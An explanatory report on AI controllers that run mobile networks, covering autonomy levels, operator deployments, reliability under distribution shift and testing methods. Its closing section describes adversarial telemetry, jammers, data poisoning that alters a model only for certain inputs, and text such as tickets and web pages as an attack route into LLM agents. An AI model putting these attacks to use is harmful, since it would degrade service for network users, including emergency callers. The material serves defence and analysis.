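# Reliability, consistency and interpretability of AI systems that control telecommunications networks

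## How AI is used to run telecom networks

The equipment in a mobile network has thousands of settings, which control, for example, how strongly an antenna transmits, which of two overlapping cells serves a phone, and how much capacity an ambulance service gets when many people nearby are streaming video. Engineers used to fix most of these settings in advance and revisit them when something broke. 5G, the current generation of mobile technology, has more settings, and their best values can change from minute to minute, so operators have begun using AI to adjust them. A *controller* is an AI system, together with the software around it, that changes network settings itself or decides which changes to make.

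Operators adopt autonomous networks (AN) mostly to cut costs and repair faults faster. TM Forum, an industry association of operators and their suppliers, surveyed 125 people at 80 companies about these networks. Its report *How telcos worldwide are implementing AN* lists the leading motives as cheaper operation, automatic detection and repair of faults, and simpler work for staff. The association also argues that engineers' mistakes while making changes cause most of today's outages by a wide margin. It gives no count, but a controller's errors should still be weighed against those of the people it replaces.

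### From the phone to the core network

When someone opens a video on a phone, the request passes through three parts of the network, which Farooq and Zhu (2026), in *Cyber Resilience in Next-Generation Networks*, call the radio access, transport and core domains.

A phone's signal first reaches an antenna at a base station. The base stations, including their antennas and software, make up the *radio access network* (RAN). Older base stations were sealed units from a single supplier. Newer ones are split into a radio unit, which sends and receives the signal, a distributed unit, which does the most time-critical processing, and a central unit, which handles slower tasks for several sites. Software can reshape the antenna's beam, raise or lower its power, change each phone's share of the available frequencies and time, and adjust the threshold for a handover, when a phone passes from one cell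 to the next. It can also put a quiet cell into sleep mode at night to save electricity. These settings interact. When a cell is in sleep mode, neighbouring cells must serve its phones, and a stronger signal for one user causes interference for another.

Fibre or microwave links carry the request from the base station through the transport network. Here an operator can adjust each traffic flow's route, bandwidth and priority, and routing software can send traffic around a cut cable.

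The *core network* authenticates the subscriber, sets up the data session and forwards the traffic to the internet. In 5G these functions run as software on ordinary servers, so an operator can add copies of them when load rises, or change the routing rules while the network is running. The operator can also create a *network slice*, a share of the network that serves one type of service and has its own performance targets. Farooq and Zhu say that setting up a slice for a business customer takes minutes instead of the months it used to take. A bad routing rule in the core can affect subscribers across the country, far more than the few streets affected by a bad power setting.

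### The control loop

A controller works in a loop. It collects *telemetry*, the measurements that network equipment reports, such as the load on each cell or the number of dropped calls. It uses these to estimate what will happen next, chooses a setting and applies it, then reads the telemetry again to see whether the change helped. 3GPP, the body that writes the technical specifications for mobile networks, lists similar steps in *Concepts and background*: awareness, analysis, decision and execution. It adds intent handling, which means turning what an operator or customer wants, such as smooth video in a stadium, into detailed instructions and reporting whether the network delivered it. Engineers call the loop *closed* when decisions are carried out without human involvement.

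All of this depends on the quality of the measurements. In TM Forum's survey, 61% of respondents rated data quality a very challenging obstacle, the highest figure for any data problem.

Control loops run at very different speeds. The base station makes the fastest decisions, such as which phone transmits in the next millisecond. Slower decisions can move to a *RAN intelligent controller* (RIC), a software platform for applications that control the radio network. The O-RAN Alliance, a group of operators and suppliers that promotes open interfaces between radio equipment, defines the RIC in two parts. The near-real-time part hosts *xApps*, which act within about ten milliseconds to one second. The non-real-time part hosts *rApps*, which take a second or more and may work over hours or days. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (Lu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes rApps as setting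 longer-term policy and xApps as responding to fresh telemetry. In a stadium, for example, an rApp might find from past matches that four cells overload at half-time and set a policy for sharing the load. An xApp would then move individual phones between cells, several times a second, within that policy.

Jenny Lindqvist, who heads Ericsson's cloud and software services, said that in a stadium with 75,000 spectators, about 8,000 parameters need adjusting some 1,200 times a minute, work that would otherwise take around a hundred people. The figures, which appear in ETN's *Nokia ja Ericsson tiivistävät yhteistyötä autonomisissa verkoissa*, are a vendor's illustration rather than a measurement. A rate of 1,200 adjustments a minute is one every 50 milliseconds, which is well within the range of an xApp but too fast for engineers to approve each change. They can only set limits beforehand and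 check the results afterwards. An rApp that acts once an hour leaves time for someone to review the change first, if the operator wants that.

Verizon has noted that automation platforms used to come from the equipment vendor as part of a closed system, whereas independent developers can now write applications for a RIC. This gives operators more choice, but they also have to make programs from different developers work together on the same cells.

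### Forecasting models, reinforcement learning agents and LLM agents

Three kinds of AI do most of this work, and they fail in different ways.

A *forecasting model* predicts a quantity from past data. RCR Wireless reported in March 2026 that the German operator O2 Telefónica uses AI to forecast traffic at individual sites and plans capacity with the results. The model outputs only a number, such as the expected load on one site at 8 p.m. tomorrow, so a person or another program has to turn it into an action. For example, a rule might put part of the site to sleep when the expected load falls below a tenth of capacity. Forecasts are comparatively easy to check because the operator can soon compare them with the actual load.

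A *reinforcement learning agent* chooses the action directly. Developers let it try out actions, usually in a simulator, and score each result with a number, the reward. Its rule for choosing, the *policy*, shifts towards actions that earn more. At each step *t* the agent observes the state of the network (the load and signal quality in each cell, for instance), takes an action (a new handover threshold) and receives a reward r<sub>t</sub>. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected value of

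r<sub>0</sub> + γr<sub>1</sub> + γ²r<sub>2</sub> + γ³r<sub>3</sub> + …

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. With one step a second and γ = 0.99, a reward due in 100 seconds counts for about 37% of the same reward now.

Lu and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning suits radio networks because it maximises total reward over time, and each action changes later conditions. For example, putting a cell to sleep saves power at once but may overload its neighbour a minute later. A load forecast alone does not settle that trade-off. However, the method depends heavily on the reward formula. If the formula counts only average data rate, a policy can score well while leaving a few phones at the edge of the cell with very poor service. Lu and colleagues list applications including traffic steering, energy saving and slicing, but also several obstacles. Telemetry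 arrives late and in aggregate, the number of users keeps changing, and a policy that did well in simulation may be deployed in a rather different network.

An *LLM agent* is a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, with access to software tools that let it read network data or change settings. NVIDIA, which sells chips and software for such systems, describes the program around the model in *How Telcos Build Autonomous Networks with Agentic AI*. This program takes in the goal, keeps track of what has happened so far and selects the tools. In fault diagnosis, a typical task, the agent reads an alarm, pulls logs from several systems, compares them with past incidents and proposes a repair. It may also call a forecasting model, so a single controller can contain more than one kind of AI. Several rounds of tool use take at least seconds, which is fast enough for rApps but too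 slow for most xApps.

LLM agents are the newest type of AI used to run telecom networks. Vivo, Telefónica's Brazilian operator, is testing an Ericsson service that translates engineers' plain-language requests into instructions for an LLM-driven rApp system, according to TelecomTV's *Vivo Brazil puts Ericsson's Agentic rApp as a Service to the test*. Almost a third of respondents to TM Forum's survey had already introduced generative AI, which includes LLMs, into network operations, and most of the others planned to.

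### Levels of autonomy

The industry grades how much of the loop software runs alone on a scale from 0 to 5. TM Forum's *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024) runs from manual operation (0) through assisted (1), partial (2), conditional (3) and high autonomy (4) to full autonomy (5). 3GPP has a closely similar scale, and 3GPP's *Framework approach for evaluating autonomous network levels* sets out who does which task:

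| Level | Execution | Awareness | Analysis | Decision | Intent handling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | People | People | People | People | People |
| 1 | Shared | Shared | People | People | People |
| 2 | System | Shared | Shared | People | People |
| 3 | System | System | Shared | Shared | People |
| 4 | System | System | System | System | Shared |
| 5 | System | System | System | System | System |

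The step from Level 3 to Level 4 matters most for safety because at Level 4 the system takes over decision-making entirely, although people still help to set the goal. At every level, 3GPP gives a decision that a person has reviewed priority over the system's own if the two conflict.

A grade usually applies to a task rather than to a whole network. TM Forum assesses *scenarios*, each of which combines one operational job with one part of the network, such as fault management in the RAN. For example, Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (2026) reports that Australia's NBN Co, working with Ericsson, gained a Level 4 validation in June 2026 for handling atmospheric ducting, a weather condition that bends radio signals and degrades wireless broadband. Ericsson says the system predicts the degradation, isolates the cause and applies a fix, with automatic rollback (a return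 to the last working configuration), and needs no human intervention in the standard operational flow. This leaves open how often something non-standard happens and who is on duty when it does.

Some people in the industry think the scenario approach makes operators look more automated than they are. In Fierce Network's *How automated are operator networks today* (2026), Gabriele Di Piazza of Blue Planet, a network automation company, argues that automating one function does not put an operator at Level 4. His colleague Kailem Anderson said a very large North American carrier privately places itself between Levels 1 and 2. Blue Planet sells automation and benefits when operators feel behind, so its claims alone are weak evidence. But the grading does make it easy for operators to overstate their level, because they choose the scenario.

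Telecoms Tech News reports that TM Forum had awarded 40 validations to 17 operators by June 2026. Operators' levels are lower when assessed across all their operations. In a TM Forum survey, 21% of respondents placed their companies at Level 3 or above, up from 19% a year earlier. GSMA Intelligence, the research arm of the mobile operators' trade body, found that more than two thirds of operators were at Level 2 or below, according to TelecomLead's *GSMA Intelligence* (2026). Figures in IBM's *Navigating autonomous networks* imply that about 28% are at Level 3 or 4, including 6% at Level 4. The three sources roughly agree that between a fifth and a third of operators are at Level 3 or higher.

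The consultancy Accenture's estimate is the outlier. Fierce Network's *Accenture: 79% of telcos still at Level 0/1 network automation* reports that Accenture put roughly 79% of operators at Level 0 or 1, which would leave about 21% at Level 2 or above. The surveys may differ because respondents graded the whole company in one and its better departments in another. All of these figures rest largely on operators' own reports, and none of them measures how well the automation works.

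### Three deployments

Deployments in the United States and Germany show how advice and direct control sit side by side, often within one operator.

On 3 November 2026 Verizon and Ericsson announced that Verizon plans to roll out the Ericsson Intelligent Controller across its US network this year. The product is a platform for rApps, the applications that control the network. Ericsson's wider automation platform offers more than 100 of them. One, the Cell Shaper, adjusts the coverage of antenna arrays. The companies say it runs in the field around the clock in a fully autonomous closed loop. Verizon has also written its own rApp, which manages the handover of home-broadband devices from 4G to 5G. The company says this removes the need for staff to step in when a handover fails.

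Three more rApps have yet to be tested and deployed at Verizon: an anomaly detector, a root-cause explainer and an optimizer. Their names suggest that the detector and explainer only provide information and that the optimizer might act on the network, but the announcement doesn't make clear whether the optimizer will need an engineer's approval. According to Ericsson, the Cell Shaper raised download speeds by up to 8.9% and upload speeds by up to 8% (dpa-AFX, *Ericsson, Verizon To Deploy AI-native Network Automation*, 2026). These figures are the best results, and the companies publish no average or baseline alongside them and don't report how often the application made service worse.

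Deutsche Telekom's RAN Guardian Agent, which went live in November 2025, prepares the German network for concerts, matches and other events that draw crowds. It consists of several LLM agents built with Google's Gemini 2.5. According to Deutsche Telekom, one agent searches public websites and social media for coming events and estimates their size and location. Another checks whether nearby antennas can carry the expected traffic and recommends measures. A third carries out the measures, for example by reallocating capacity or adjusting configurations, and records what it did. The company says the first agent automatically verifies its own findings, but mentions no approval by an engineer before the third agent acts on a recommendation. A wrong date or an inflated crowd estimate could therefore affect antenna settings unless a later step catches it. Deutsche Telekom claims that work which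 took about an hour now takes a few minutes, but it gives no error rate.

O2 Telefónica has been more cautious with its LLM. RCR Wireless reported in March 2026 that the company's Network Operations Agent suggests diagnostic steps and likely solutions from previous cases, answers engineers' questions and helps to train new staff. The engineers make any changes to the network. O2 Telefónica wants to process more incident tickets automatically. Its parent, Telefónica, counted a dozen Level 4 use cases at the end of 2025 and expects to reach Level 4 overall in 2030. A separate, less prominent AI system already adjusts network resources directly to match demand and save energy. O2 Telefónica says such measures have cut the electricity costs of its antenna network by around 10%.

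### Availability, security and resilience

A controller can affect a network's availability, its security and its resilience, and these can move in different directions.

*Availability* is the share of time in which the network provides service. If it runs for an average time U between failures and repairs take an average time R, availability is U / (U + R). A network that fails every 1,000 hours and takes one hour to repair has an availability of 99.90%. Faster repair is one of the main promises of AI. TM Forum reports that China Mobile claims an average cut of 30% in the time to resolve faults and complaints after reaching Level 4 in its operations centres. In the example, a 30% cut in repair time would raise availability to 99.93%. But if the AI also caused extra failures, so that one came every 700 hours, availability would fall back to 99.90%. A cell that technically works but gives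 its users a very poor connection may also count as available.

*Security* is protection against people who try to read, alter or disrupt data or systems without permission. A network can be fully available while an intruder copies its traffic. Controllers give attackers another target, because whoever takes over an application on the RIC can change the settings it controls. Farooq and Zhu warn that vulnerable xApps or rApps could spread faulty policies throughout the RAN.

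*Resilience* is the ability to withstand a disruption and recover from it, whether the cause is an attacker, a flood or a software error. Farooq and Zhu also include anticipation and adaptation in their definition. A second fibre route adds resilience even while the first is intact. Disruptions are difficult for an AI controller because that is when its telemetry is likely to be incomplete and least like its training data.

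TelecomTV's *The week in AI-native telco (31 Oct-6 Nov 2026)* (2026) asked how much autonomy an operator can safely give an AI agent without proof of what the agent did, why it did it, and whether it stayed within its limits. The answer depends on three properties of the controller. *Reliability* is how dependably it acts correctly in all the conditions it meets, including rare ones. *Consistency* is agreement among outputs when one system receives the same problem twice, when a new version replaces an old one, or when two controllers manage the same cells. *Interpretability* is how well people can find out why a controller made a decision and predict what it will do next.

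## Reliability when conditions are rare or extreme

A reliable controller has to act correctly in rare conditions as well as ordinary ones. Average accuracy, the share of all its decisions that are correct, is a poor guide to this because ordinary conditions dominate the average. Suppose a controller is right 99.99% of the time in normal weather and always wrong in severe storms, and storms take up 0.1% of the year. Its average accuracy is

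0.999 × 0.9999 + 0.001 × 0 ≈ 99.89%

An operator who saw only that figure would have no reason to suspect that the controller fails in every storm.

Robustness is a narrower property than reliability. A controller is robust if small changes in its inputs, such as a noisy reading or a missing measurement, don't make its decisions much worse. A robust controller can still make bad decisions in a storm, which changes many inputs at once and by large amounts.

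The network's availability can also differ from the controller's reliability. Availability may not fall if the controller crashes and the cells keep running on their last settings, or if the controller moves too many phones to a congested cell.

### Scattered and clustered errors

In an illustrative network of 10,000 cells, a controller that makes one decision a second in each cell makes 864 million decisions a day. At one error per million decisions, it makes 864 errors a day.

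If the errors occur at random, each cell has one about every 11.6 days. The wrong setting lasts a second, until the next decision replaces it. A phone that loses its connection can often move to a neighbouring cell. The chance that two particular neighbours both have an error in a given second is one in a trillion.

If all 864 errors occur at the four cells of one stadium as the crowd leaves, each cell gets 216 wrong decisions. If these are consecutive, they last 3.6 minutes, and phones cannot switch to a better cell because the neighbouring cells have wrong settings too. The error rate for the day is still one per million, but thousands of people could have poor service at once, and some of them may be trying to call an ambulance.

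The figure of one in a million million holds only if errors are independent. At the stadium they are not, because the same crowd produces unusual telemetry at all four cells, and the same model probably processes it. An operator therefore learns little about safety from an error rate without also knowing how the errors cluster.

### Why controllers fail in unfamiliar conditions

Errors cluster mostly because of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. In the simplest case, only the input telemetry changes. For example, a stadium may report loads far above anything in the training data, while the rule that links load to the right setting still holds. *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (2025) distinguishes two harder cases. In a concept shift, the telemetry looks the same as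 before but the correct answer is different. In a dataset shift, both change.

The most obvious cause of unreliability in rare conditions is a lack of examples. Training adjusts a model to reduce its average error over the training data. If one example in 10,000 comes from a storm, storms contribute very little to that average, and a model can handle them badly and still score almost as well. Waiting for more data has limited benefit, because another year of telemetry from a city adds billions of ordinary measurements and perhaps two or three severe storms, each with its own pattern of damage.

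Traffic also changes gradually, as people move into a new housing estate or take up a new video service, and forecasting models go out of date. Engineers call this drift. The usual remedy is to retrain the model on recent data, but this takes computing power, so someone has to decide how often to do it. In *ADORN*, Subudhi, Chirumamilla and colleagues (2026) trained a reinforcement learning agent to make that decision. They took eight traffic scenarios with very different averages and variances from the Colosseum traffic dataset and built a set of forecasting models, each specialised in one kind of traffic. They divided the average forecast error by the average traffic and counted a result above 25% as drift. The agent loses more points for ignoring drift than for retraining needlessly. At an error of 35%, it gains 80 points for retraining and loses 100 for doing nothing.

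By the end of training, the agent retrained about one to three times in each round of eight decisions, compared with eight times for a policy that always retrained and about four for one that chose at random. The policy that always retrained had the lowest forecast error, so the agent gave up some accuracy to save computing. Subudhi and colleagues report that performance stayed within their limits. However, their experiment covers only movement among eight known kinds of traffic, and a crowd unlike any of them would have no specialist model.

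New equipment can suddenly make a model wrong. Modern base stations and phones send signals in narrow beams, which they choose from a numbered list called a codebook. An AI model may learn that a certain pattern of signal measurements calls for beam 12. A concept shift occurs if an update installs a different codebook, because beam 12 may then point somewhere else even though the antenna, the street and the phone are the same. Zeulin, Galinina and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Beam Management* that 5G standards leave most codebooks to manufacturers, so a model may have to work with many of them. They also warn that even small changes in an antenna's configuration may degrade a model that worked well on the original.

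An operator can adapt the model with data from the new equipment, but this takes several minutes or much longer, and some phones lack the computing power for it. The operator could also keep a catalogue of models for different sites and devices. Zeulin and colleagues argue that a catalogue isn't enough, because it may hold models only for popular devices and because hardware and software in the field deviate from what the developers assumed. They conclude that operators also need to monitor performance and be able to fall back on conventional beam selection. *AI-Native Open RAN* (2026) describes negative transfer, in which reusing a model in very different conditions makes it perform worse because of what it learned in the old ones.

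The remaining cause is the simulator, which developers use because trial and error on a live network would disrupt customers' service. According to *MORPH* (2026), custom simulators often leave out the retransmission of damaged data, the capacity that control messages use, and processing delays. These effects tend to grow as a network fills, so a simulator without them is probably least accurate under heavy load, when the operator most needs accuracy. Training on a physical testbed avoids this problem, but learning is slow and sometimes unstable, and a testbed covers few situations.

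### A test with the same gap as the training data

The standard protection against a bad model is to test it on held-out data, which developers set aside before training. Alavirad, Raghothaman and colleagues (2024) show how this test can miss a serious weakness in *Principles and Methodologies for AI/ML Testing in Next Generation Networks*, a report for a research group of the O-RAN Alliance. They work for VIAVI, Keysight and Dell. VIAVI and Keysight sell test equipment and gain if operators test more, but others can check their example because it uses a public dataset and an open-source model.

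The task is to choose beams for vehicles on a simulated city street. The model receives a simplified overhead map that marks the vehicle needing a signal with one value, other vehicles with another, and the road with zeros. It then picks one of 61 pairs of transmitting and receiving beams. Software generated the data by simulating the traffic and tracing how radio waves bounced off buildings and cars.

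Alavirad and colleagues found two gaps in the data before they looked at the model. One pair of beams was the right answer in more than half of the examples, so a program that always chose it would score above 50% without learning anything. When they plotted the positions of the receiving vehicles, nearly all lay along one diagonal of the square area the model was supposed to cover, and two corners were empty.

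The developers had split the data at random, so the training and test sets had the same empty corners. The test score therefore measured accuracy only along the diagonal, and would have been the same whatever the accuracy in the corners. A larger test set drawn from the same data would have made the score more precise but still would not have tested the corners.

To explore the missing areas, Alavirad and colleagues flipped the maps horizontally, which moved the vehicles to the opposite diagonal. They had no correct answers for these new maps, so they measured how certain the model was. For each map the model gives a probability p<sub>i</sub> to each pair of beams, and the *entropy* of its prediction is

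H = −Σ p<sub>i</sub> log<sub>2</sub> p<sub>i</sub>

Entropy is 0 if the model puts all its probability on one pair and about 5.9 if it divides it evenly among all 61. The flipped maps produced a different distribution of entropy values from the originals, which suggests that the model had not learned to handle those parts of the square. This evidence is indirect because entropy measures certainty, and a model can be certain and wrong. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many beams the model would get wrong in the corners.

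Agarwal and Nene (2026), in *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy*, use the example to argue that such a model would appear to work perfectly in testing and then give worse service to people away from the diagonal. This overstates how well the model did. Its accuracy rose on the training data but not on the held-out data, a sign that it had memorised examples. An ordinary test would therefore have raised doubts about the model, but would not have shown where it was weak. Agarwal and Nene compare it to a real-world model trained on data from well-equipped areas, which may then serve rural or poorer districts badly.

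The plot that showed the gap could be drawn without a trained model or any correct answers. An operator can make the same check for any controller by comparing where and when the training data was collected with where and when the controller will work. Storms can be missing from the training data just as the corner of the square was, but the operator may not have a map that shows the gap.

### RANPilot and planned changes

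Operators know about some shifts in advance because they cause them, for example by adding a cell or changing a policy. *RANPILOT* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, SIGCOMM 2026) examines how these changes affect AI models and whether operators can prepare the models beforehand.

Yu and colleagues first measured how adding a cell to a test network affected two models. The first predicted data rates for video streaming. Its predictions began to lag behind the real rates, and videos stalled often. The second, for detecting faults, raised many false alarms because it classified normal interference from the new cell as an anomaly. Most of the traffic still resembled the training data. To find the rest, they compared every two-second stretch of measurements with the training data by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two sets of measurements have the same proportions and falls as the proportions diverge.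 For 8% of the traffic, even the closest training example scored below 0.7. The video model's errors were concentrated in this 8%, where they rose above 10 megabits per second.

After the network changed, the video model took 29 minutes of retraining to recover and the fault detector took 20. Training new models from scratch took 31 and 21 minutes, so retraining the old ones saved only a minute or two. Most of the delay came from waiting for enough data from the changed network.

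RANPilot tries to produce that data before the change, in three steps:

1. It builds a simple virtual copy of the planned network from ten minutes of real measurements. It replays the measurements for the parts that will stay the same. For a new cell it adjusts them for distance, interference and the new handover rules.
2. A model trained to continue sequences of measurements stretches the ten minutes of synthetic data to an hour and adds variety. It learns from earlier changes to the network, and the operator's AI models then train on the result.
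3. After the real change, RANPilot picks out the live measurements that differ most from the usual pattern and trains on those first.

The virtual network uses rough approximations. When several radio units share a link, for example, it sets the chance of losing a packet at 1 − e<sup>−2S/C</sup>, where S is the traffic on the link and C is its capacity. Yu and colleagues took the factor 2 from measurements. They argue that AI models depend more on how cells interact than on exactly how radio waves travel, and their results support this for the changes they tried. A rival simulator that traced radio waves in detail matched the general trend in data rates but missed the sharp fluctuations after a change.

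The testbed consisted of two software-defined radios, ordinary OnePlus and Xiaomi phones, and open-source network software, and experiments ran indoors and outdoors. The main baseline, TenaxDoS, keeps retraining on new data after the change. Another baseline, CORAL, tries to align the old data with the new, but it brought almost no benefit. Yu and colleagues measured "AI downtime", the time from the change until a model reaches 95% of its best performance.

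| Task | Change | AI downtime with retraining afterwards | AI downtime with RANPilot | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting video data rates | New cell | 29 min | 1.7 min | 94% |
| Sharing capacity among phones | New cell | 26 min | 4 min | 85% |
| Sharing capacity among phones | New objective for the AI | 21 min | 3 min | 86% |
| Detecting faults | Two radio units share one distributed unit | 19.6 min | 1.3 min | 93% |
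| Detecting faults | Two cells interfere | 23.7 min | 2.4 min | 90% |

The main result is a cut of 85–94%, with a cut of 95% in one further case, a new handover policy. All three steps contributed. In the video test with a new cell, the virtual network alone reduced data collection time from 25 minutes to 7.9, adding the stretched data reduced it to 2 minutes, and using all three steps reduced it to 0.9.

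During AI downtime, phones stay connected but the model performs badly. RANPilot needs about a quarter of an hour or more to prepare before a change, which is reasonable because operators plan such changes hours or days ahead. Prepared models don't always run at full accuracy from the moment of deployment, although Yu and colleagues say they do. In their own results, when two radio units shared a distributed unit, the prepared fault detector began at 89.1% accuracy, against 99.9% for the best achievable model. That is far better than the unprepared model's 30.3%, but it still means about one wrong classification in nine.

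More important for rare events, RANPilot assumes that the ten minutes of real data represent the site and that only the network changes, while the surroundings and people's behaviour stay much the same. The synthetic data became slightly less accurate when two kinds of setting changed at once, and noticeably less accurate at a site with no previous coverage. The method targets single base stations with one to four cells and doesn't yet model changes to beamforming. Yu and colleagues explicitly exclude unplanned changes such as mass gatherings and new obstacles that reflect radio waves. RANPilot is good evidence that operators can prepare AI for scheduled upgrades, but it offers little help with unplanned events such as floods.

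Operators usually respond to an unplanned change only after the model has begun to fail. *AgentRAN* (2025) describes an experiment with such a change in spectrum shared by several operators. An xApp predicted when a base station would interfere with another operator's cells. The developers trained its model on data from a phone moving in a loop between three points, then sent the phone into an area the data didn't cover. Accuracy fell to 43% on one stretch of the new route. An LLM agent detected that interference alerts were increasing despite the xApp's actions, gathered new measurements, retrained the model on both areas and installed the new version. *AgentRAN* reports that accuracy then recovered significantly.

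The experiment shows that software can detect an unannounced shift and repair the model without an engineer. But the alerts were signs of harm, so the repair began only after the interference had started. A lasting change, such as a new bus route, leaves time to retrain the model, but a crowd that leaves a stadium in twenty minutes might be gone before an operator had enough data to do so.

### Preparing for conditions outside the data

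Developers can instead try to make a controller cope with unfamiliar conditions from the start. One way is to draw the simulator's number of users, their speed, the signal loss and other conditions at random from wide ranges in each training run, so that the agent can't rely on any single combination. *MORPH* reports that such methods make agents more robust to unseen traffic but still depend on synthetic data. Varying these conditions doesn't add effects that the simulator leaves out, such as processing delays.

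The RANPilot experiments tested this idea with a baseline that added random noise and time shifts to the old measurements, with the amount of noise matched to real data. After the network changed, the resulting video model performed nearly as badly as one with no preparation. The change had altered how cells hand phones to each other, and noise doesn't reproduce that. Variation helps when it includes the mechanism behind the shift, which a developer has to know or guess. For this reason, Lu and colleagues want runtime monitoring and rollback to accompany policies trained in simulation.

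Suppose a developer lists conditions c, each with a frequency p<sub>c</sub>, and L<sub>c</sub> is the controller's average loss in that condition. Ordinary training minimises the overall average loss, Σ p<sub>c</sub>L<sub>c</sub>, whereas worst-case training minimises the largest L<sub>c</sub>, however rare that condition is.

Ordinary training and worst-case training can select different policies. In an invented example, policy A drops 1% of calls on normal days and 40% in storms, while policy B drops 2% and 10%. If storms take up 0.1% of the time, A drops 1.04% of calls overall and B drops 2.01%. Ordinary training would select A, and worst-case training would select B. An operator that chooses B accepts twice as many dropped calls on normal days in exchange for a quarter as many in storms. That may suit an ambulance service's network slice but not home broadband. *AI-Native Open RAN* includes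 robust learning, the family of methods to which worst-case training belongs, among current approaches to distribution shift. Worst-case training protects only against the conditions its developers list, and they are unlikely to list a kind of failure they have never seen.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs is less ambitious than making the controller right in strange conditions, but it lets an engineer or a simpler program take over. If operators monitor only the controller's results, customers will have felt the effects by the time those results look bad. *AI/ML Life Cycle Management for Interoperable AI Native RAN* (2025) says that 3GPP has focused mostly on outputs, and it recommends that operators also track the statistics of the inputs. 3GPP's studies of the reports that phones send about their radio signal found that a change in the inputs may degrade a model. Input statistics can also help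 the operator choose a better stored model, if one exists for similar conditions.

A detector needs a threshold, such as the 0.7 that Yu and colleagues used to pick out drifted traffic. A threshold that is too strict causes many false alarms, while one that is too loose misses real shifts. A detector that checks each of 10,000 cells once a minute makes 14.4 million checks a day. If one check in a thousand raised a false alarm, staff would receive 14,400 a day and soon ignore them. *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* sets two goals for a detector, few false alarms and few missed drifts, but improving one tends to worsen the other.

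Input monitoring also can't detect a pure concept shift, in which the telemetry looks normal and only the right answer has changed, as with the new codebook. An operator therefore needs to monitor results as well as inputs. An unusual input doesn't prove that the controller is wrong, since a good controller may handle a record crowd well. Switching it off whenever an input is unusual could make service worse.

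Ericsson's *Trustworthy AI for Telecom Systems* (2026) recommends two kinds of test that developers can run before deployment. In an *invariance test*, the tester changes an input in a way that should make no difference and checks that the output stays the same. For instance, listing a cell's neighbours in a different order should not affect which one takes over a phone's connection. In a *directional expectation test*, the tester makes a change that should move the output in a known direction and checks that it does. For example, an energy-saving controller should not become more likely to put a cell to sleep when the load on that cell rises.

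These tests suit rare events because they don't require a known correct answer. A tester can invent telemetry for a crowd twice the size of any on record and still know that the cell should stay awake. Ericsson gives no results for them, so it's unclear how many real faults they catch. A controller can also pass them and still fail in practice. For example, it might add capacity when the crowd grows, but only a tenth of what people need. The change the tester expects can also be wrong in extreme conditions. More transmission power usually helps a phone with a weak signal, but in a packed stadium it may cause enough interference to leave everyone worse off.

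### Can anyone certify behaviour in an unrecorded event?

No combination of these methods can certify how a controller will behave in an event that nobody has recorded. Part of the difficulty is statistical. If a controller makes n independent decisions without an error, a tester can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/n, so three million correct decisions would support a claim of less than one error per million. The example network makes that many decisions in five minutes, but a test during five quiet minutes at night wouldn't show how the controller behaves in a storm. The decisions also aren't independent, because the same model made them all in similar conditions.

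When measuring a controller's reliability in storms, it makes sense to count each storm as one trial. The controller would have to come through 29 storms without a serious failure before an operator could be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than one in ten. This assumes that future storms resemble past ones and that nobody changes the controller or the equipment in the meantime, which is unrealistic over 29 storms. For an event without precedent, there are no past trials to count.

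Simulated trials can fill part of the gap. Alavirad and colleagues recommend testing under high loads, extreme inputs and other adverse conditions. If a controller fails in simulation, the operator has good reason not to deploy it. Passing is weaker evidence, because the tester may not have imagined the right event and the simulator may not represent it properly. LLM agents are even harder to test because, as Ericsson notes, testers can't work out in advance every sequence of actions such an agent might take. Even tests of every network condition would therefore not cover everything it could do.

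An operator can show only that a controller passed specified tests over a specified range of conditions, and that a guardrail outside the model will keep transmission power within fixed limits whatever the model outputs. If the guardrail works, those limits will hold even in an unprecedented storm. This prevents certain failures, but it doesn't ensure that people in the storm will be able to make a call.

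Some events also go unrecorded only because operators don't share them. Agarwal and Nene found that AI failures in telecom networks remain largely undocumented because operators fear for their reputations and few rules require them to report failures other than security breaches. A controller may therefore encounter a situation that is new to its developers but that engineers at another company have already dealt with.

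## Reliability when inputs are falsified

Storms can produce unusual telemetry, but an attacker can produce it deliberately and search for the telemetry that a controller handles worst. An *adversarial input* is one that somebody has deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong output. The alteration may be too small for an engineer to notice.

The rarity of a failure in normal operation gives no protection against falsified inputs. Suppose a controller fails badly on one combination of measurements that arises naturally only once in ten billion decisions. At the example network's 864 million decisions a day, that would happen about once every 12 days, at one cell, for one second. An attacker who found that combination and could reproduce it might present it to the same cell every second for an hour.

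An attacker simply looks for the largest loss within reach, however rarely it would occur in nature. If L is the controller's loss, x the true input, δ the change to it and ε the largest change the attacker can make, the attacker tries to find

max L(x + δ), where the size of δ is at most ε

An attacker's access and resources limit which inputs they can change and by how much. Testing a controller with random noise is a poor guide to its security because random changes rarely hit its weakest point. In *How to Attack and Defend NextG Radio Access Network Slicing*, Shi, Sagduyu and colleagues (2021) found that a jammer that learned where to direct its interference was much more effective than one that chose at random.

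### Which inputs an attacker can change

Radio conditions are the input most exposed to falsification. Phones measure the signal strength of nearby cells and report it, and anyone with a cheap transmitter can interfere with those measurements. Encrypting the report doesn't help, because the measurement is already wrong when the phone sends it.

Cells also report their own load and data rates to the RIC. Someone who controls a cell, or can intercept its link to the RIC, could falsify these reports. In the open-source RIC software from the O-RAN Software Community, one xApp writes incoming telemetry to a database and other xApps read it from there. One false report can therefore influence several xApps.

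*Data poisoning* is the falsification of training data. Ericsson notes that it can bias a whole model or change its output only for particular inputs. The second effect is harder to find, because the model behaves normally in any test that doesn't include those inputs. *Adversarial Attacks in AI-Driven RAN Slicing* (Tashman and Cherkaoui, 2026) cites work by Lacava and colleagues showing that poisoned data could manipulate the decisions of reinforcement learning xApps and severely degrade network performance.

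Frequent retraining gives an attacker more chances to poison a model. RANPilot, for example, prioritizes unusual live measurements, so it could train first on falsified ones. Ericsson recommends keeping training data and recording where it came from, so that investigators can examine it after an incident.

LLM agents add text to the list: trouble tickets, equipment logs, chat messages and web pages.

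### Interference with a connection-management xApp

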